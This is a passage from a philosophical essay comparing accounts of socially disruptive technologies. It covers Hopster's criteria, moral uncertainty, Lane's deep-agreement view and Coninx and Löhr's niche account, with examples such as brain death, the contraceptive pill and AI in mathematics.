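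Hopster could reply that pace is only one contributing factor, and that the depth and range of printing's effects make up for their slowness. This reply is consistent with his method but hard to reconcile with calling pace a "defining aspect" of disruption. The European Parliament study he quotes in support describes disruption as change that occurs "relatively quickly or dramatically", which includes changes that are dramatic but slow.

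A better reply would be to measure pace separately for each arrangement that a technology disrupts. Printing could then have disrupted the book trade quickly and the law slowly. AI would score high for pace in mathematics, while its score in the labour market would remain undecided. This fits Hopster's view that disruption always depends on context, but it means giving up a single score for each technology.

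### Reversibility

Hopster's example of a technology with effects that are hard to reverse is solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. He thinks it could alter the course of civilisation for centuries. Irreversibility is more closely tied to transformation than to disruption, which may be why he treats it as a subsidiary criterion. It also matters indirectly, because people usually have stronger moral concerns about changes they can't undo.

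In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) describe AI's effects on mathematics as permanent, writing that mathematicians could not go back to their former way of working even if AI stopped improving. This is plausible because models can now produce a decent result within an hour, and universities can no longer treat papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. But they were writing in the first year of the change, and such early judgements can be wrong.

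AI seems hard to reverse as a capability, but many of the institutional arrangements that people build in response to it are easier to change. Publishers can revise their rules on authorship, for example, and the organisers of the Mathathon redesigned their event within weeks.

### The archetype and the missing threshold

Hopster says an archetypal SDT meets all seven criteria: its effects are deep, wide-ranging, important to people, ethically salient, rapid, uncertain and hard to reverse. He thinks the printing press, electric lighting and the internet fit this description to a substantial degree, and that there is a good case that AI and the other emerging SDTs he names do too.

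AI is closer to the archetype of a socially disruptive technology than it was in 2021. Hopster had to classify it largely by its potential then, but by late 2026 it had disrupted at least the settled way mathematicians assign authorship and credit. It scores high on the first five criteria. Its pace varies between domains, and it is too early to be confident about reversibility.

Hopster gives no threshold that separates SDTs from other technologies. Coffee capsules, for example, disrupted a market and raised some ethical issues, so they meet a few of the criteria to a small degree, but it is unclear how much more they would need to count as an SDT. A natural reply is that a graded concept doesn't require a sharp border. People can tell who is taller than whom without agreeing on a minimum height for "tall".

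Unlike height, disruptiveness is measured on seven scales rather than one. Without weights, the criteria can rank two technologies only if one scores at least as high as the other on every criterion. Genome editing probably ranks above coffee capsules by this test. But solar radiation management may be harder to reverse than blockchain, while blockchain already affects more areas of daily life, and the criteria don't determine which is more disruptive overall. The list is also open, so a new criterion could change an existing ranking.

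This matters for a research programme that has identified sixty SDTs and has to decide which to study. AI will come near the top under almost any choice of weights, but the order of technologies in the middle of the list will depend on the weights, which Hopster doesn't provide.

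## Objections and rival definitions

Even with agreed weights, the seven criteria would only rank technologies by how disruptive they are, without settling what makes a change disruptive. Hopster defines disruption as the breakdown of a stable arrangement, but arrangements can end without much trouble. Refrigerators ended daily ice deliveries, for example, and left nobody unsure how to keep food cold. Several philosophers think disruption involves something more, but they disagree about what.

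### Disruption as moral uncertainty

In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) imagine a world in which the contraceptive pill changes sexual morality without disrupting it. People urge one another to be chaste and faithful one year, then celebrate reproductive autonomy the next, when the pill arrives. They have to break some old habits, as people do when they move from the country to the city, but they simply adjust.

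The thought experiment is an objection to an earlier theory, according to which technology disrupts morality by upsetting moral routines. In the imagined world, these routines change completely without confusion or intense debate. Disruption can also occur when routines stay the same. A chip that let parents choose their children's characteristics might disturb people deeply before anyone had used it.

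According to Nickel and colleagues, the imagined world lacks moral uncertainty. In a real disruption, people don't know which values apply to their situation, or how to apply them. This distresses them, and they respond with moral inquiry, a search for values and concepts that their community can accept. In an earlier paper, *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, Nickel (2020) stresses that such uncertainty is more than a feeling, because people lack sufficient reason to settle a moral question and so don't know their own obligations or what they may expect of others.

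The history of brain death fits this account well. In 1955 the neurologist C. Miller Fisher found that doctors had no language for describing comatose patients. Two years later, anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he replied that it was for doctors to define death. Two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his reply. One reported that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep such patients alive, and the other that they could withdraw artificial support.

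The account also excludes some controversies. Carmakers' software for evading emissions tests caused outrage, but few people were unsure whether it was wrong, so Nickel and colleagues don't count it as a moral disruption. Social media is a harder case. They suggest that it divides people into groups that no longer inquire together, which would disrupt morality without making them uncertain. They accept that their account may not cover every kind of disruption.

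### Lane's two objections

Benedict Lane of TU Delft thinks the uncertainty account misses what is most distinctive about social disruption. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, Lane (2025) sets five standards for a good account: it should distinguish a disrupted practice from a healthy one, fit people's experience of disruption, identify something irreducibly social, allow for progress, and explain how technologies cause disruption. Lane mainly objects that the uncertainty account doesn't identify what is unhealthy about disruption or what is social about it.

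The argument about healthy practices has three premises:

1. An account of disruption should distinguish a disrupted moral practice from one that works well.
2. The uncertainty account identifies disruption by the inquiry that follows it, which is antagonistic, personally risky and demanding.
3. Moral inquiry that works well is also antagonistic, personally risky and demanding.

These features therefore can't show that a practice is disrupted. Lane supports the third premise by comparing moral inquiry with science. The philosopher Imre Lakatos held that competition between rival views drives scientific progress, and Karl Popper thought that scientists must defend a theory stubbornly to discover its strengths. In ethics, Elizabeth Anderson argues that people learn what is right partly by facing blame and criticism from those they have wronged. A calm debate among people with nothing at stake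 might leave an unjust arrangement in place.

The argument about the social element also has three premises:

1. An account of social disruption must identify something irreducibly social.
2. On the uncertainty account, uncertainty starts in individuals, and a group is uncertain when its members are.
3. A large number of uncertain individuals is only a sum of individual states.

If so, the account describes many people having the same problem, which isn't yet a social disruption.

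The argument about healthy practices is stronger against the description of inquiry than against uncertainty itself. A scientist who defends an unpopular theory usually knows what would count against it, unlike doctors who couldn't tell whether a patient was dead, even if both situations led to heated debate.

The argument about the social element depends on how one reads Nickel and colleagues, who also allow that people can be "mutually uncertain". Nickel had already written that people are in moral disruption "together", because those who are unsure of their obligations don't know what to expect of one another. Lane agrees with that remark but thinks the later paper treats collective uncertainty as individual uncertainty on a larger scale. The objection is therefore a reason to give a clearer account of mutual uncertainty, but it doesn't show that uncertainty is the wrong basis for explaining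 moral disruption.

### Disruption as the loss of deep agreement

Lane instead defines social disruption as the breakdown of "deep agreement", the mostly unspoken agreement that people need in order to disagree usefully. Two doctors, for example, can usefully argue about whether a patient has died only if they agree on what would show it. More evidence can't repair the breakdown, because people no longer agree on what the evidence would prove. The community has to decide together how to use its concepts, as it did when it recognised brain death.

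This helps with the case of social media. Groups that share neither values nor an understanding of the facts have lost much of the agreement that would let them inquire together, even if every member feels certain.

Lane bases the proposal on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of what it means to follow a rule. Wittgenstein argues that people who understand a rule don't already have in mind what it requires in every new case. A new case raises the question of how to interpret the rule, and any further rule for interpreting it raises the same question. People's confidence can't settle the question either, because then whatever seemed right to them would be right.

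The philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated the problem with a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 and 68 and now has to add them. The person's earlier answers don't prove that answering 125, rather than 5, would be continuing in the same way. Lane concludes that the standard for continuing in the same way comes from the community's agreement in judgement, and that nothing deeper explains why its members agree.

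But if nothing explains the agreement, it is hard to see how a technology could destroy it. Lane admits that the account therefore fails the fifth standard, which is to explain how technologies cause disruption. On this view, SDTs are only "occasions" for the breakdown of agreement, and nobody can "get ahead" of disruption by predicting it. This is a serious problem for a research programme that studies emerging technologies for their potential to disrupt.

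Lane is more sceptical about prediction than the argument requires. Even if nothing explains why people usually agree, researchers can study the conditions in which they stop agreeing. The ventilator separated heart and lung function from brain activity, so doctors had a kind of patient they had not seen before. Ethicists could look for other technologies that separate the features a concept relies on. Their forecasts would sometimes be wrong, but that is true of most forecasts about society.

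The claim that disruption makes progress through inquiry impossible is also hard to reconcile with the history of brain death. Nickel and colleagues describe more than a decade of inquiry by neurologists, transplant surgeons and others before a Harvard committee published its criteria for brain death in 1968. Lane could reply that these people were restoring deep agreement rather than inquiring on the basis of it. But they restored it by comparing cases and by proposing and criticising definitions, which is what Nickel and colleagues mean by inquiry.

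Hopster counts changes to a single person's thinking or senses as technosocial disruption. Lane also finds it "strange" to include effects that have no social component, and so would exclude a brain implant that changed only its user's experience.

### Disruption of a niche

In the preprint *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* (2025), Sabrina Coninx and Guido Löhr defend an account that includes both personal and social disruption. *Philosophy and Technology* published the peer-reviewed version online in March 2026. They borrow the concept of a niche from evolutionary biology and use it to mean the settled way a living thing relates to its environment. Animals partly construct their own niches, for instance by building nests. Humans do so to an unusual degree, and because they build with technology, new technologies can easily disrupt their niches.

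Coninx and Löhr define a technological niche disruption as a process, brought about through technology, that interrupts or overturns the niche of a group or a person. Those affected can't go on as before and have to adapt. The preprint's abstract equates disruptive technologies with these disruptions, but the published abstract says that the technologies cause them. The published wording is better because a technology such as a ventilator is a machine, not a process.

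Coninx and Löhr find niche disruptions at four scales:

- **Evolutionary time:** control of fire changed people's diet, bodies and social life.
- **Generations:** the ventilator forced societies to revise their concept of death.
- **A lifetime:** a "deathbot", a chatbot that imitates a dead person, may interfere with how someone grieves.
- **A moment:** a notification breaks someone's concentration.

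Coninx and Löhr argue that individuals should be included because these scales are connected. A change in a society's niche always affects the people within it, while a change in one person's niche may or may not spread. Firearms, for instance, force societies to change their laws and also affect the people who carry them. Coninx and Löhr cite Saarinen, who argues that people often arm themselves to feel safer and then come to see more danger.

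This is a good reason to study personal and social disruption together, but it doesn't make every personal disruption social. Coninx and Löhr can avoid Lane's objection because they write about "disruptive technologies" in general, which may be socially or personally disruptive. Hopster could make the same distinction without giving up his interest in individuals.

Coninx and Löhr adapt Hopster's criteria to separate disruptive technologies from merely influential ones. They keep four of the criteria and add a fifth, "meaningfulness", which partly covers valence and ethical salience. They think it suits individuals as well as groups. They suggest that generative AI might score high on all five.

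| Criterion | What it measures | Case for a high score for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | How far a technology challenges basic norms, concepts, habits or abilities | It changes what it means to be an author |
| Range | How many domains it disrupts | It affects health care, education, science and personal relationships |
| Pace | Whether change outruns people's capacity to make sense of it | No separate argument |
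| Reversibility | How hard its effects are to undo | Its impact is unlikely to reverse |
| Meaningfulness | How significant people consider it, especially for their self-understanding | It affects what people regard as a genuine relationship, including a romantic one |

Coninx and Löhr's ratings for AI are more an illustration than an assessment. Their argument about range lists domains that AI affects but doesn't show that AI has disrupted them. Their five criteria omit uncertainty, one of Hopster's seven, although they discuss it elsewhere as a source of harm. Their list is open, so they could add it.

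A more serious problem is that the niche account may include too much. Coninx and Löhr write that a disruption requires people to establish new ways of dealing with their environment, and that slight changes to existing practices aren't enough. A notification that interrupts someone's reading doesn't meet that condition. Constant notifications might, if they change how a person pays attention, but then the disruption lasts much longer than a moment. Grading disruptions by depth would give trivial cases a low score but wouldn't explain why they count as disruptions at all.

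The account is better at explaining who benefits and who suffers. People can respond to a disruption by moving away, changing their habits and skills, or altering their surroundings. All three require resources. Someone who dislikes a country's permissive gun laws can move abroad only with enough money, a legal right to migrate and no ties that prevent it. Someone who can't use a computer may lose access to information and contact with other people as social life moves online.

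Coninx and Löhr also give an example that is awkward for Lane. Smartphones and dating apps made it easier to share intimate images without consent, and people came to call this "revenge porn". Coninx and Löhr, following Hopster's later work, object that the term reflects the perpetrator's perspective, because it suggests that the victim deserved revenge. People therefore gained a shared concept that harmed the victims further.

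Lane holds that a response counts as having been right all along if the community ultimately recognises it as appropriate. Lane could say that the community may still change its mind about "revenge porn", but is inclined to take "ultimately" to mean when a particular disruption ends. On that reading, a community could make a harmful term the right one by settling on it, at least until the next disruption.

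### The 2026 definition and the change of view on valence

In 2026 Hopster revisited his definition with Joel Anderson and Björn Lundgren. They intend their new definition to identify technologies that warrant further ethical analysis specifically because they are socially disruptive. Their examples include deepfakes, cultured meat and birth control technologies.

The new definition has a more practical purpose than Hopster's 2021 version, which left it to ethicists to decide which SDTs deserved attention. It links the label to the reason for studying a technology. A technology can raise serious moral questions without being an SDT in this sense. For example, the software for evading emissions tests deserved criticism because it was deceptive, which was clear without a theory of disruption.

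Anderson and colleagues also change the focus of the ethical analysis. They emphasise that SDTs challenge people's capacities for normative orientation and for coordinating joint action, and that people may have unequal access to the resources they need to cope.

Normative orientation is the ability to tell what one ought to do. Halsband (2025) explains in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* that people can lose it when a technology disrupts the concepts that guided them, as the ventilator did with "dead" and "alive". Hopster and colleagues had already described social disruptions as "provoking normative disorientation" in ESDiT's 2023 textbook. Adding joint action brings the account closer to Lane's, because people can each have a clear opinion and still be unable to act together.

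The history of the contraceptive pill illustrates all three concerns. Nickel and colleagues report that the pill made American adolescents question their attitudes to casual sex. Doctors disagreed about whether it was a medical treatment, which made it unclear whether they or family planning clinics should have authority over it. Black women had particular reasons to distrust birth control programmes because of the legacy of slavery and coercive practices in clinics, but they also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children. The pill thus raised different problems for different groups, which Nickel and colleagues call "differential disruption".

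Deepfakes could cause similar problems. Coninx and Löhr cite Viola and Voto's hypothesis that deepfakes may eventually erode people's special trust in photographs and videos. People would then find it harder to agree on what had happened and what to do about it. Fewer people might bother to make abusive deepfakes, but women would have suffered most of the harm in the meantime.

Cultured meat, which producers grow from animal cells, is less clear-cut. Lane imagines a world in which it replaces livestock farming without any moral ambiguity, and considers this change momentous but not disruptive. If disruption consists in disorientation and failures of coordination, the size of the change to farming doesn't determine whether cultured meat is an SDT. Ethicists would need to ask, for instance, whether it leaves people unsure how to treat animals or whether farming communities have the means to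 adapt.

*A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance*, a proposal to complement the EU's risk-based AI Act, keeps versions of Hopster's seven criteria and adds "differential impact", which would make inequality one factor in how disruptive a technology is. For Anderson and colleagues, inequality also concerns who has the resources to cope.

In 2021, Hopster left open whether disruption is good or bad. In the clearest change from that position, Anderson and colleagues now hold that SDTs characteristically have a negative valence, at least in a "narrow" sense, because disruption is burdensome. This judgement is pro tanto, meaning that the burden counts against the technology but other considerations can outweigh it. An SDT may still contribute to significant social and moral progress.

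Nickel had considered a similar view, that moral uncertainty always harms people because they can't act well as moral agents if they don't know their obligations. He also argued that it seems odd to say that giving up a bad norm harms anyone, and that uncertainty can be a sign of careful thought. He therefore compared the view with a weaker version, on which uncertainty does no harm when it leads to moral progress or expresses careful thought, but didn't choose between them.

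The pro tanto view can handle the problem about bad norms. A family in the 1950s that didn't know whether a relative was alive bore a real burden. The norms that eventually emerged have saved many lives, and that benefit can outweigh the burden without showing that it never existed. Lane, who also calls disruption pro tanto bad, compares it to an illness that prompts someone to live more healthily. Coninx and Löhr come close to this view. They deny that disruption is inherently negative but accept that it always has "transition costs".

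If the pro tanto view is right, Hopster's 2021 criterion of valence needs revision. It treats strong feelings, positive or negative, as a sign of disruptiveness. But people who are delighted with a technology may be responding to its benefits, which are weak evidence of how hard the transition was.

Home pregnancy tests, another case that Nickel and colleagues discuss, show why the transition and the outcome should be judged separately. When the tests appeared in the late 1970s, they let women learn of a pregnancy earlier and more privately. Many doctors opposed them, and one practitioner called for legislation to limit the use of "such potentially dangerous kits". Buying a test could also expose a woman to gossip, so many women travelled to other towns to get one. People later came to celebrate women who took control of their reproductive lives. That change was progress, but during the transition,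 women who could afford to travel had an easier time than those who could not.
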